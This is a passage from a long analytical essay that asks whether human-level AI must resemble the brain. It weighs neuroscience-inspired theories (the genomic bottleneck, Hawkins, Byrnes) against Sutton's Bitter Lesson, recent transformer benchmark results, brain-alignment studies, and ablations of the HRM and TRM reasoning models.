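Zador calls this mismatch the genomic bottleneck. Because of it, the genome must contain compact rules for wiring a brain and cannot contain the finished brain the way a file contains a trained network. A very short rule can produce a huge network. For example, "connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours" would produce a grid of any size.

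The genome is too small to hold the weights of a language model, which fill terabytes. *The data black hole at the center of AI* concludes from this that evolution can't be the equivalent of training such a model. But the genome's size limits how much information evolution can pass on, not how much experience it took to discover that information. A short set of rules may be extremely hard to discover, and evolution tested its rules on what Zador calls "countless quadrillions" of individuals. So evolution could still explain much of the gap in data. That would arguably strengthen the case for neuroscience, because researchers might be able to learn the rules by studying the brain instead of repeating the search.

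*Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024), which Zador co-authored, tested whether such compression works. The researchers used a small network as a "genome" and a large one as a "brain". The small network took the labels of two neurons in the large one and gave the strength of the connection between them. They trained the large network briefly on handwritten digits, trained the small one to predict the resulting weights, rebuilt the large network from those predictions, and repeated the cycle 500 times.

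The small network had 322 times fewer parameters than the large one it generated, but the large one recognised 94% of new digits before any further training. Guessing would have got 10%, and an ordinary fully trained network got about 98%. When the small network had 1,038 times fewer parameters, the large one still recognised 79%.

So a small genome can encode a useful ability. It is less clear whether it can make a brain learn faster. On a harder set of photographs, the compressed networks started out performing better but improved at the same rate as others. Starting from the digit network didn't help a network learn to recognise clothing. Compression did help in some other cases. When the researchers transferred only the first layer of the photograph network to a task with house numbers, the compressed version reached 50% accuracy in 3.2 passes through the data, against 4.8 for an uncompressed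 one. A simulated cheetah with compressed wiring also adapted faster to stronger gravity.

These results are encouraging, but the networks are compressed far less than a human genome would require. The method also allows each generation to pass on what it learned, which biological evolution does not. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) extends the approach to recurrent networks and again finds that heavily compressed networks perform as well as others, but only on two small tasks.

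Brains might also need less data simply because they are larger. The two essays put the human brain at 100 to 150 trillion synapses, 15 to 20 times their estimates of the number of weights in a frontier model. DeepMind's 2022 "Chinchilla" study gives a way to estimate how much this helps. It models a language model's loss as

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, and the other quantities are constants, with α about 0.34 and β about 0.28. If developers divide their computing power optimally between size and data, the size term A/N^α is about 0.82 times the data term B/D^β. An infinitely large model would have no size term, so its data term could be 1.82 times as large for the same loss. It would then need 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5, times less data. This falls far short of 100,000, though nobody knows whether the formula holds so far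 outside the range the study tested.

So I don't expect size alone to close the gap, but the solution may not have to come from neuroscience. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* describes several methods that learn from less data. One program, EfficientZero V2, learns a model of a video game and uses it to plan ahead. After two hours of play per game, its average score is above the human baseline, though it beats people in only 15 of 26 games.

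Human-level AI may not need to learn efficiently. *The data black hole at the center of AI* stresses how wasteful current training is but accepts that companies can afford it, because they can spread the cost of learning a skill over billions of uses. This works for common tasks but less well for jobs that keep presenting new problems, where the argument from efficiency is most convincing.

### Abilities that animals have and AI lacks

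The remaining argument is that animals can do things that present AI can't, so engineers should study how brains do them. Zador and colleagues (2022) proposed the "embodied Turing test" to direct attention to these abilities. An artificial animal, either a robot or a simulation, passes if its behaviour can't be told apart from the real animal's. An artificial beaver might have to build a dam, and an artificial squirrel to jump through trees. The researchers suggest starting with simple animals such as worms and flies and working up through fish and rodents to primates, using recordings of real animals as the standard.

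Some researchers propose matching animal intelligence before attempting human intelligence, because evolution spent hundreds of millions of years on perception and movement, whereas abstract thought may be less than 100,000 years old. They infer that going from animal to human intelligence would be a much smaller step than matching animals.

AI has not developed in that order. Machines learned to pass professional exams before anyone built a convincing artificial mouse. Evolution may have taken a long time to develop movement for reasons that don't affect engineers, who can train a network on text people have already written. The embodied Turing test is a good test of artificial animals, but recent history is strong evidence that passing it isn't a necessary step towards human-level AI.

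*NeuroAI and Beyond* gives an updated list of three gaps: AI can't interact with the physical world, it doesn't keep learning as animals do, and it wastes energy and data. The paper grew out of an August 2025 workshop with about seventy researchers and programme managers.

The claim about the physical world is too strong. By June 2026, Waymo's driverless cars had covered about 200 million miles on public roads, according to *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*. Housework is a better example of the gap that remained in mid-2026. Zador and colleagues say that no existing system can make an omelette in an unfamiliar kitchen, and *The data black hole at the center of AI* says that millions of hours of demonstrations have not been enough for robots to do complex, open-ended tasks.

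Zador and colleagues blame robots' limitations partly on their bodies. Most robots are rigid, and separate teams usually design the body and the controller, whereas an animal's body and brain evolved together. Springy tendons, for example, store and release energy during walking, so the nervous system has less to do. But *The data black hole at the center of AI* points out that a person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours. If people can do useful work with these bodies, the larger problem is probably the software.

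The claim about learning is better supported. A doctor can learn from every patient, but developers generally fix a model's weights when training ends. Language models can learn a surprising amount within a conversation, often picking up a new notation from one example, but they don't keep it in their weights. Developers can let a model look up documents, give it a longer context or train it further. Zador and colleagues regard these as workarounds, and say that further training tends to damage what the model already knows. Even *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, which argues that current methods lack no major ingredient, lists continual learning as an unsolved problem.

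One idea AI could take from neuroscience is to learn slowly and then act fast. When you turn your head, a reflex moves your eyes the other way within about 10 milliseconds to keep the image steady. New glasses make this reflex slightly inaccurate. The cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain, detects the error and corrects the reflex over hours or days, and the correction then moves to a faster circuit in the brainstem. Robots could similarly separate safe, fast reflexes from slower learning.

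The list of gaps has changed a lot since 2019, when Zador's list included language, reasoning and common sense. In 2022 he and his colleagues still said that language models struggled with causal reasoning and physical common sense. By 2026 the report called frontier models "impressively robust" within language. Engineers closed much of that gap mainly by scaling and better training, which should make us cautious about claims that closing the remaining gaps requires neuroscience. But the same methods may not work for robots, because useful data for them is much harder to collect.

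Not every definition of AGI includes housework, either. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition, for example, covers only non-physical tasks. Learning on the job could matter much more than housework, since office workers also have to deal with new clients, tools and problems.

### Hawkins's thousand brains

The arguments so far leave open what engineers should copy, but Hawkins answers that question in *A Thousand Brains* (2021). He builds on the neurophysiologist Vernon Mountcastle's proposal that the whole neocortex repeats one basic circuit, the cortical column. Hawkins estimates that a human has about 150,000 columns. He theorizes that each one learns models of whole objects, whereas the usual view is that early sensory areas detect only simple features.

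Consider a column that receives signals from one fingertip as it touches a mug. The theory works roughly as follows:

1. The column keeps track of where the fingertip is on the mug. It does this in a reference frame, a set of coordinates fixed to the object, so a handle has the same location however you turn the mug.
2. When the finger moves, the column uses the movement to update the location.
3. At each location, the column stores what the finger feels. Its model of the mug is a collection of these pairs of locations and features.
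4. To recognise an object later, the column compares new pairs with its stored models and rules out objects that don't fit.
5. Columns share their remaining candidates through long-range connections and settle on an object that fits them all. Hawkins calls this voting.

Suppose one finger feels a curved rim, which could belong to a mug, a bowl or a glass. Another feels a handle, which could belong to a mug or a suitcase. Only a mug fits both, so a hand can recognise in one grasp what a single finger would need several movements to identify.

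Hawkins got the idea of reference frames from grid cells, neurons in an older part of the brain that help animals keep track of where they are. He proposes that similar cells exist throughout the neocortex. His most speculative proposal, and the most important for AGI, is that people also use reference frames to organise abstract ideas such as mathematics.

One objection is that similar wiring needn't mean the same algorithm, since computer chips with similar circuits can run very different programs. Hawkins would reply that the neocortex handles vision, touch and language with much the same tissue, so a common method is the simplest explanation. Zador partly agrees, saying that the visual and auditory areas have quite similar wiring, though each has its own peculiarities. But he describes the idea of a common circuit as long-standing speculation.

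Hawkins's theory would be seriously undermined if neuroscientists recorded from touch areas while an animal explored objects and found no cells that tracked locations on those objects. It would also be undermined if blocking the long-range connections between columns made no difference to how quickly an animal using several fingers recognised an object. Poor performance by software based on the theory would be weaker evidence against it as an account of the brain, since the programmers might have implemented it badly, but it would be a good reason for engineers not to use it.

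### A learning system and an innate system

Byrnes also thinks that the neocortex is roughly uniform, but he focuses more on how other parts of the brain steer its learning. In *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*, he describes the neocortex as a general learning machine that finds patterns in its inputs, builds a predictive model, and uses the model to choose actions that increase rewards. The older brainstem and hypothalamus contain evolved instincts. They supply the rewards and direct attention, for instance by marking human speech as worth listening to. Adam Marblestone, a co-author of the 2022 paper on the embodied Turing test, has argued for a similar division.

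The genome can't contain a rule such as "fear the neurons that represent spiders", because those neurons get their meaning only through learning. The brain may solve this problem with a crude innate detector that triggers fear in response to small, scuttling shapes. Another part of the brain would learn to predict this response from activity in the neocortex. Once it had linked thoughts about spiders to the fear response, the word "spider" could cause fear even with no spider in sight. In this way, a few simple innate signals could attach goals to ideas that the genome doesn't specify.

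This fits the genomic bottleneck well, since a learning rule and a set of drives take much less information to specify than a list of synapses. But Byrnes and Marblestone seem to disagree about which part explains why people learn from so little data. According to *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Marblestone thinks the more important product of evolution was the loss functions, the signals that define the brain's goals. Byrnes, according to *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, attributes most of the difference to a learning algorithm that nobody has discovered yet.

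That is also the main weakness of the proposal as a guide for engineers. Byrnes says that the neocortex uses some techniques we understand and others we don't, and he calls his confidence that researchers already vaguely understand its algorithms a "not-terribly-justified gut feeling". He replies that engineers need only the learning algorithm, not every instinct, and that this is a much smaller target than the whole brain. He thinks they could build AGI without understanding human social instincts, though understanding them would help make it safe.

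Some evidence suggests that innate drives help. Many early programs failed at *Montezuma's Revenge*, the Atari game in the old Metaculus definition of AGI, because its rewards are so rare. DeepMind's Agent57, which got extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations, beat the standard human score on it and on 56 other Atari games. But the comparison measured final scores, not how quickly the program learned. If programs with a rich set of drives still needed far more experience than animals, Marblestone's explanation would look much weaker.

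Byrnes's theory would be hard to defend if neuroscientists found that the neocortex has detailed knowledge of particular things before it could have learned them. Faces are a good test. Zador reports that monkeys raised without seeing any faces prefer them when they first see one, and that humans and other primates have an area of cortex specialised for faces. Byrnes can explain the preference as a brainstem instinct that directs the animal's eyes towards faces, which the cortex then learns to recognise. He would find it much harder to explain a cortical area that could tell faces apart in an animal that had never seen one.

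## The arguments that AI need not resemble a brain

Hawkins and Byrnes both want engineers to find out how the brain does something and then build it into a machine. The best-known argument against building in such knowledge is Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Sutton, who co-invented temporal-difference learning, argues that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that can use increasing computing power have beaten methods that rely on researchers' knowledge of a problem.

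### The bitter lesson

Sutton's evidence is historical. In 1997 the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, mainly by searching huge numbers of possible moves. This dismayed researchers who had tried to program human understanding of chess. Programs succeeded at Go about 20 years later by combining search with learning from games against themselves. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical models beat programs with built-in knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, networks that learn their own features replaced programs that looked for hand-chosen ones.

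Each time, Sutton says, built-in knowledge helped at first, but progress then levelled off, and the breakthrough came from scaling up search or learning. He attributes this to the exponentially falling cost of computing. In Sequoia Capital's 2026 interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he assumes that computing power doubles every 18 months, or grows about 100-fold in ten years. Suppose expert knowledge improves a program as much as ten times more computing power would, but also makes it too complicated to benefit from faster machines. At Sutton's rate, a general program without that knowledge would catch up in five years.

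Some of Sutton's examples also relied on specialised knowledge. Grandmasters helped tune how Deep Blue judged positions. Sutton also admits that modern vision networks still use convolution, so one of his main examples combines large-scale learning with a structure borrowed from neuroscience. His argument does have some support from outside these examples. The encyclopedia article *Bitter lesson* cites a reinforcement learning study in which general techniques for stabilising training outperformed improvements designed specifically for that field.

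Sutton's lesson is compatible with Byrnes's hope of finding a general learning algorithm in the neocortex, provided the algorithm improves with more computing power. Sutton objects to building in "how we think we think", and his examples are simple ideas about space, objects, other agents and symmetry. He wants researchers to build in only "meta-methods" that can discover such things for themselves. The brain's learning rule, if anyone found it, would be a meta-method.

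Sutton's argument is more of a problem for Hawkins, whose cortical columns have built-in coordinates for objects. Sutton's prediction concerns what happens to built-in structure as computing grows, and it doesn't depend much on where the structure came from. Hawkins could answer that he got the idea from grid cells and not from introspection, but that wouldn't do much to exempt it from the prediction. Sutton describes animal learning as a source of "inspiration but not constraint".

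### Sutton against language models

Many engineers cite *The Bitter Lesson* as a reason to scale up language models, but Sutton is less sure. He told Sequoia Capital that these models are both a good and a bad example of the lesson. They use enormous amounts of computing power, but they also depend on human knowledge from text that people wrote, and the supply of that text is finite. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake language models.

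Sutton also argues that language models have no real goal. In *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 podcast interview, Patel suggested that their goal is to predict the next word fragment. Sutton answered that this doesn't count as a goal because predicting text changes nothing in the world. A language model learns what a person would say in a situation, whereas an animal does something, sees what happens and learns from that.

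Patel replied that developers already train language models by reinforcement learning, and that a model that won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad surely had the goal of solving the problems. Sutton thinks mathematics is a special case because its rules are known in advance, while the consequences of acting in the physical world have to be discovered. Patel asked why developers couldn't start with a language model and let it learn from experience. Sutton agreed that this is possible in principle, but said researchers who start from human knowledge always get stuck relying on it, though he admitted he was speculating about why.

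The weakest part of Sutton's case is his argument from how researchers behaved in the past. That pattern is a reason for suspicion, but it doesn't show that a language model is a bad starting point. Sutton also says that anyone who understood a squirrel would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence. In 2026 he put skilled use of language at 20 to 25% of intelligence, but he didn't say how to measure this.

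The most famous argument for scaling comes from a researcher who agrees with many advocates of brain-inspired AI that today's models lack something animals have. Unlike some of them, he expects the remedy to be a better learning algorithm. Algorithms belong to the middle of Marr's three levels of analysis, and engineers might find a better one without studying neurons.

### What the Wright brothers took from birds

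Whether the history of flight supports copying nature depends on what the Wright brothers learned from the birds they studied.

In May 1900 Wilbur Wright wrote to the engineer Octave Chanute that buzzards seemed to recover their balance in a gust by twisting the tips of their wings. The brothers controlled their machines the same way, using cables to twist the wings. Yet in 1941 Orville wrote that he couldn't think of anything they had first learned from birds, although they had watched birds closely. He compared learning to fly from birds to learning a trick from a magician, whose movements make sense only to someone who already knows what to look for.

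Much of their progress came from measurement. Engineers at the time calculated a wing's lift as

L = kSV²C,

where S is the wing's area, V is the airspeed, C depends on the wing's shape and angle, and k is a constant for air. When their 1901 glider produced much less lift than this predicted, the brothers built a wind tunnel and tested about 200 small wings. They also concluded that the accepted value of k was about 50% too high. No amount of birdwatching would have told them that.

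The Wright brothers may have taken one principle of control from birds, but they ignored feathers and flapping. Cronin (2014) argues in *It works like the brain. So?* that a system can be like the brain in many ways, only a few of which will matter. It is hard to tell in advance which ones.

The comparison with flight fails because the Wrights had an equation to test their wings against and could see whether a machine flew. AI researchers have no such equation for intelligence, and *The human brain may not be such a great model* (Genetic Literacy Project, 2020) concludes that learning principles from biology is probably the fastest way to understand intelligence. Flight shows only that copying nature is sometimes unnecessary. The abilities of systems unlike the brain are better evidence of whether it is unnecessary for intelligence.

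### The record of transformer-based systems

Hurt's *AI and the Human Brain* reports the view that it is "no accident" that the most biologically inspired models have performed best. That view fits convolutional networks well, but not transformers. Besides lacking feedback, as The Transmitter points out, a transformer has no working memory of its own and relies on an input that gets longer at every step. It also has no sense of time. A chatbot asked to wait ten seconds before naming the capital of Canada can't do so without running a separate program.

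ARC-AGI-3 is a good test of such systems because its designers wanted to measure what AI still lacked. It consists of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, tried it on about 500 members of the public, and people can solve every game. When ARC Prize released it in March 2026, the best AI model scored less than 1%. By late July, Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.16%.

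In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% with another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. The standard one lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The other also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between turns and compresses long conversations, using features that OpenAI designed. Only the 62.7% is comparable with the earlier scores. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises the many reports, including TNW's own, that compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that an older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored with the standard harness.

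The harness seems to matter as much as the model. Astra scored 96.7% with OpenAI's memory features even when its reasoning setting was "none". OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already argued in July that the standard harness understated what GPT-5.6 Sol could do. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims a nearly perfect score for Claude Opus 5, but it is a vendor's advertisement for the harness used in the test. If these results hold up, much of what looked like a lack of intelligence in earlier models was a lack of memory, which programmers fixed with ordinary software.

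ARC Prize also found that Astra, with OpenAI's memory features, needed fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines in this way.

Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of 50 research-level mathematics problems, in July 2025, when the best model solved about 5% of them. In June 2026, Epoch corrected errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and released a new Tier 4 set of 43. Astra scored 97.6% on this set, which OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* rounds to 98%. The 5% and 97.6% scores come from different sets of problems, but the corrections can't explain most of a rise that large.

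METR estimates a model's time horizon by timing skilled people on a range of mostly software tasks, then finding the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. METR put this at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. It later corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026, and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours. METR considers anything above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks of that length. The time horizon can therefore no longer show how good the best models are.

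These systems are hard to call narrow when one model can work out the rules of an unfamiliar game and also solve research mathematics problems. Their success also shows that none of these abilities requires a brain-like design. But all three tests use tasks that have a definite end and are easy to mark. ARC Prize says that its games are deterministic and much simpler than the real world, and that it isn't claiming Astra is AGI. An auditor has to work with colleagues and follow unclear instructions, and mistakes can go unnoticed for a year. High scores are some evidence that a transformer could learn such a job, but they don't measure how well it would do it.

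### Brain-like structure that nobody designed

Some neuroscientists think that language models have come to resemble brains without being designed to. If so, the claim that AI need not resemble a brain could mean either that engineers need not copy the brain on purpose or that a system can do without any resemblance at all.

The usual evidence is that a language model's internal activity predicts brain activity. *Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems* (2026) describes a typical procedure:

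1. People listen to or read stories in a scanner that tracks blood flow in the brain.
2. A language model processes the same stories, and the researchers record the activity x₁, x₂, … of its units.
3. For each small region of the brain, they find the weights w₁, w₂, … for which w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … comes closest to the recorded signal, allowing for the delay in blood flow.
4. They use these weights to predict the signal for new stories, and calculate the correlation between prediction and recording.

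Language models often correlate more closely with the brain as they get better at language. *Do Large Language Models Think Like the Brain?* (2025) compared 14 open models and found that training them to follow instructions improved both their performance and their match with the brain. The middle layers also matched the brain better than the last layer did.

A language model's ability to predict brain activity is weaker evidence that it resembles a brain than it may seem. *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity* (2026) explains that a good prediction shows only that a weighted sum of the model's activity contains information found in the brain, not which parts of the activity are responsible. A model represents many aspects of language at once, and the match could come from any of them.

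The match between language models and brain activity could even have a trivial cause. In *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, Feghhi and colleagues (2024) re-examined some widely used brain recordings. Brain signals from neighbouring moments are similar, so if researchers split the data randomly, a test item often has a near neighbour in the training data. With random splits, a feature that recorded only closeness in time predicted brain activity better than language models did.

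Researchers can also create a resemblance to the brain without meaning to. Slashdot's *Study Urges Caution When Comparing Neural Networks To the Brain* discusses a 2022 MIT study of networks that learn to track their position. Earlier work had suggested that such networks naturally develop units like the brain's grid cells. According to one reader's summary of the study, the networks rarely develop these units unless researchers steer the training towards them, and they learn the task just as well without such units.

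A language model may not need to match the brain to predict words, either. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) describes a version of BERT, an older language model, that researchers trained to match brain activity poorly. Its match with recordings from six people fell significantly, but its ability to model language did not. Understanding language involves more than predicting words, so the resemblance may still have been useful in other ways.

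Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, have better evidence because they changed a model's activity and observed the effects. They started from global workspace theory, which holds that most of the brain's specialised processes run separately and unconsciously. According to the theory, a small amount of information enters a shared "workspace", where many processes can use it and a person can report it.

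They looked for something similar in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by Anthropic, where the research took place. Let h be the list of numbers that represents the model's state at a given layer and word fragment. The researchers calculated how a small change in h would affect the final layer, both at that fragment and at later ones, and averaged the effect over a thousand texts:

J = average of ∂h(final) / ∂h

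Multiplying h by J and converting the result into word scores gives a list of words the model is ready to output, even if it never outputs them. The researchers call the part of the activity that corresponds to a few of these words the "J-space". It accounts for at most 10% of the variation in activity at any layer.

In one test, they asked the model to think of a sport. The J-space contained "soccer", and when they replaced this with "rugby", the model said it had been thinking of rugby. They repeated the test with many categories, splitting each idea's representation into the part inside the J-space and the much larger part outside it. Swapping the part inside put the new word among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the part outside.

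Swapping "Spanish" for "French" while the model processed a Spanish passage made it identify the passage as French. When asked for the local word for "hello", it answered "Bonjour", but it continued to write in fluent Spanish. This looks very much like the division between reportable and automatic processing in people.

Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, stress that neither the model's design nor its training required such a division, which apparently developed because it was useful. They helped to create the workspace theory, and Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* says the company invited their comments, so they aren't entirely disinterested. But they also list important differences between Claude and the brain. A brain keeps its workspace active through feedback loops,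 which a transformer lacks, and probably has specialised cells for it. Information enters the human workspace suddenly, in an all-or-nothing way that the researchers have only partly demonstrated in Claude. The model also has no body and no lasting memory of its own experiences.

The finding supports both sides. If training produces useful brain-like structures by itself, engineers don't need neuroscience to build them. But the finding also suggests that flexible reasoning may require something like a workspace, in which case a general intelligence would have to resemble a brain at the level of its algorithms, even if nobody designed it to.

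### LeCun's objection and the problem of long tasks

Yann LeCun, who pioneered convolutional networks, thinks scaling up language models won't lead to human-level AI. The French magazine Alliancy reported in September 2026 that he calls them "not a viable path". In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he proposed a different design, centred on a world model that predicts the consequences of possible actions. A planner would choose the actions with the best predicted result. The world model would leave out unpredictable details, so it could predict whether a cup will fall, for instance, without predicting every reflection on its surface.

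He has also argued that language models must fail at long tasks because they produce one fragment at a time. If each fragment has a probability e of being a fatal mistake, the chance of getting through n fragments is

(1 − e)ⁿ.

With e = 0.001, a model would complete 1,000 fragments correctly about 37% of the time, and 5,000 less than 1% of the time. But the formula assumes that a model can't correct its mistakes. Patel described models that detect halfway through a problem that their approach is wrong and start again. The time horizon that METR measures also grew more than 270-fold between GPT-4 and Claude Mythos Preview, so models must have become much better at avoiding mistakes, correcting them or both.

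Reliability is still a serious problem, because a time horizon is the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing. Suppose a model with a 16-hour horizon is equally likely to fail in any minute of a task. It would have an 80% chance of completing a task of about five hours, and a 99% chance of completing one of about 14 minutes. Few employers would accept an accountant who failed at half of all two-day jobs. The actual failure rate probably varies during a task, but the model would still be highly reliable only on tasks much shorter than its horizon.

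LeCun's point about world models is more convincing for robots than for computer work. ARC Prize found that Astra wrote down the rules of each game in its own shorthand and used them to plan. In one game, with a harness that let it run code, it wrote a program to check its predictions against what happened. This is also evidence against Sutton's claim that language models can't be surprised. But these games have fixed rules, which makes them much easier to model than a physical setting such as a kitchen.

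LeCun could be right about language models even if neuroscience is not the answer. Engineers would train his world model by gradient descent, like other networks, and his main argument for it is that a machine needs to predict and plan.

### Learning after deployment

Sutton's most persuasive criticism, which Zador and colleagues share, is that a language model's weights don't change while people use it. He bases this criticism on what he calls the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is so much more complicated than any mind that no amount of training can prepare a system for everything it will meet. Astra's notes and stored reasoning are enough for learning a new game, but it is an open question whether notes would be enough for years of work.

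Khurram Javed, Sutton's former student and business partner, says that the programming tool Cursor collects data from many users and updates its model in batches, which limits how much old knowledge the model loses during further training. This can improve the tool for everyone, but it is a poor way to teach a single copy of the model about a particular office.

Sutton says this forgetting is "totally curable". Ordinary gradient descent uses one step size η for every weight. He would give each weight wᵢ its own:

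wᵢ ← wᵢ − ηᵢ ∂L/∂wᵢ

The network would learn these step sizes too. Most would be tiny, which would protect old knowledge, while a few weights could change quickly. His second remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps adding new units with random weights. Without them, a network uses up the variety it started with and gradually loses its ability to learn.

Sutton and Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to develop these methods, so they have a financial reason to be optimistic. They hope to have the algorithms working within a couple of years, and they say developers would have to train a new model from scratch to use them. The first remedy resembles elastic weight consolidation, which also protects important weights and which DeepMind's researchers linked to the synapses of mice. Engineers could therefore reach much the same solution from mathematics or from neuroscience. Neither group has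 yet shown that it works in a large language model that keeps learning while in use.

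## How brain-inspired designs have fared in tests

A brain-inspired program can do well for reasons that have little to do with the brain. Its designers usually combine the brain-inspired idea with other changes, such as a new way of training, so they can't tell from a high score alone which change helped. Engineers find out through ablation, in which they remove or replace one part and run the test again. Few brain-inspired designs have gone through this as thoroughly as the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which went viral soon after its release in June 2025.

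### A slow module and a fast one

*Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tries to overcome a weakness of transformers, which have a fixed number of layers and so can do only a fixed amount of computation before each output. Language models get around this by writing out their reasoning, which the paper calls "a crutch". Wang and colleagues wanted a small network to reason internally by running the same layers repeatedly. Ordinary recurrent networks are bad at this because they tend to settle into a steady state after a few steps, and further steps change very little.

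The remedy comes from the cortex, where higher areas integrate information over longer periods than sensory areas do. HRM has two modules, both built from transformer layers. The fast module updates its state z_L at every step i. The slow module updates its state z_H only once every T steps:

z_L(i) = f_L(z_L(i−1), z_H(i−1), x)

z_H(i) = f_H(z_H(i−1), z_L(i)) if i is a multiple of T; otherwise z_H(i) = z_H(i−1)

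Here x is the puzzle. While z_H stays fixed, the fast module moves towards a steady state. When z_H changes, the module has to settle again, so the computation can go on for longer without stalling.

In an outer loop, the network produces an answer, keeps its internal state and repeats the whole process, up to 16 times. During training, the program compares the answer with the correct one and adjusts the weights after every pass. The network also learns when to stop. Wang and colleagues justify these features biologically too, comparing the repeated corrections to brain rhythms that regulate when learning occurs.

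Wang and colleagues tested HRM on ARC-AGI-1, a predecessor of the game-based ARC-AGI-3. Each puzzle shows two or three pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. HRM has only 27 million weights, but they reported a score of 40.3%, against 34.5% for OpenAI's o3-mini-high. A transformer of the same size, trained on the same examples, scored 21%.

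HRM also found the shortest route through 74.5% of the large mazes it was tested on and solved 55% of the very hard Sudokus, after training on 1,000 examples of each. The ordinary transformer solved none. The paper also reports nearly perfect Sudoku results, but these seem to come from a version trained on 3.8 million puzzles.

### What did the work in HRM

ARC Prize tested HRM on puzzles its designers had never seen. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports that HRM scored 32% on ARC-AGI-1, which is impressive for such a small network, and 2% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize then examined the program's components.

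First the testers replaced the slow and fast modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size and kept everything else. The score fell by at most about five percentage points, and some of that drop may be because HRM uses more computing power. The outer loop mattered much more. Letting the network revise its answer once raised the score by 13 points, and going from one pass to eight doubled it. Most of the benefit came from the extra passes during training. A network trained with many passes scored over 15 points higher than one trained with a single pass, even when both had only one pass to answer.

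ARC Prize also found that HRM depends heavily on training on the puzzles it is tested on. Wang and colleagues had trained it on the example pairs from 960 puzzles, including the 400 in the test, though not on the test answers. When ARC Prize trained it on the examples from those 400 alone, the score fell only from 41% to 31%, so most of its score came from the test puzzles' own examples. To solve a puzzle, HRM receives the new grid and an identification number but not the examples, so it must learn during training which rule goes with each number. It therefore can't attempt a puzzle whose number wasn't in its training data, which is a serious limitation in a program meant to be a step towards general reasoning.

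HRM's outer loop could also be called brain-like, since brains are full of feedback, and later work supports the value of feedback on these puzzles. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) compared five designs and found that the recurrent ones, including transformers that reuse their layers, improved their answers steadily over 16 steps, while a plain transformer did not improve. *Universal Reasoning Model* (2025) likewise reports that HRM's gains may come mostly from recurrence and not from its hierarchy. But engineers already had this idea. ARC Prize points out that an earlier design, the Universal Transformer, also wrapped a transformer in a refinement loop and learned when to stop.

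### A smaller network without the biology

In October 2025, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, went further and discarded the biological justification altogether. Her Tiny Recursive Model, or TRM, has one network of two layers and about 7 million weights. She noticed that HRM's slow state was simply its current answer, in coded form, and that its fast state worked like a page of rough notes. TRM calls them y and z and works as follows:

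1. It updates the notes z six times, using the puzzle x, the current answer y and the notes so far.
2. It uses the notes to update the answer y.
3. It goes through steps 1 and 2 three times, and then repeats that whole cycle up to 16 times, as in HRM's outer loop.

The same network does both jobs. Its input includes the puzzle only when it is updating the notes, and this difference determines which job it does.

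TRM scored 44.6% on ARC-AGI-1 and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-2, against 40.3% and 5.0% for HRM on the same public puzzles. ARC Prize gave the paper first place in its 2025 awards. Jolicoeur-Martineau also changed one part of TRM at a time and measured the effect on the hard Sudokus:

| Version of TRM | Sudokus solved |
|---|---|
| Full version | 87.4% |
| Separate networks for notes and answer, as in HRM | 82.4% |
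| Notes split into several parts | 77.6% |
| Notes and answer merged | 71.9% |
| HRM's shortcut for calculating gradients | 56.5% |

Restoring the separate networks made the program worse, although it doubled the number of weights. The more striking result, in the last row, comes from changing how the program is trained. To train a recurrent network exactly, a program has to store every intermediate step and work backwards through all of them. Wang and colleagues avoided this in HRM, partly because it takes a lot of memory and partly because they thought a brain couldn't do it. They calculated the gradient from only the last step of each module. TRM works backwards through a full round of notes and answer, which is less plausible as biology. This change accounts for 31 percentage points on the Sudokus, so copying a supposed limitation of the brain seems to have held HRM back.

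Wang and colleagues had also offered evidence that HRM resembles a brain inside. They measured how many dimensions each module's activity effectively uses, with the formula

PR = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²,

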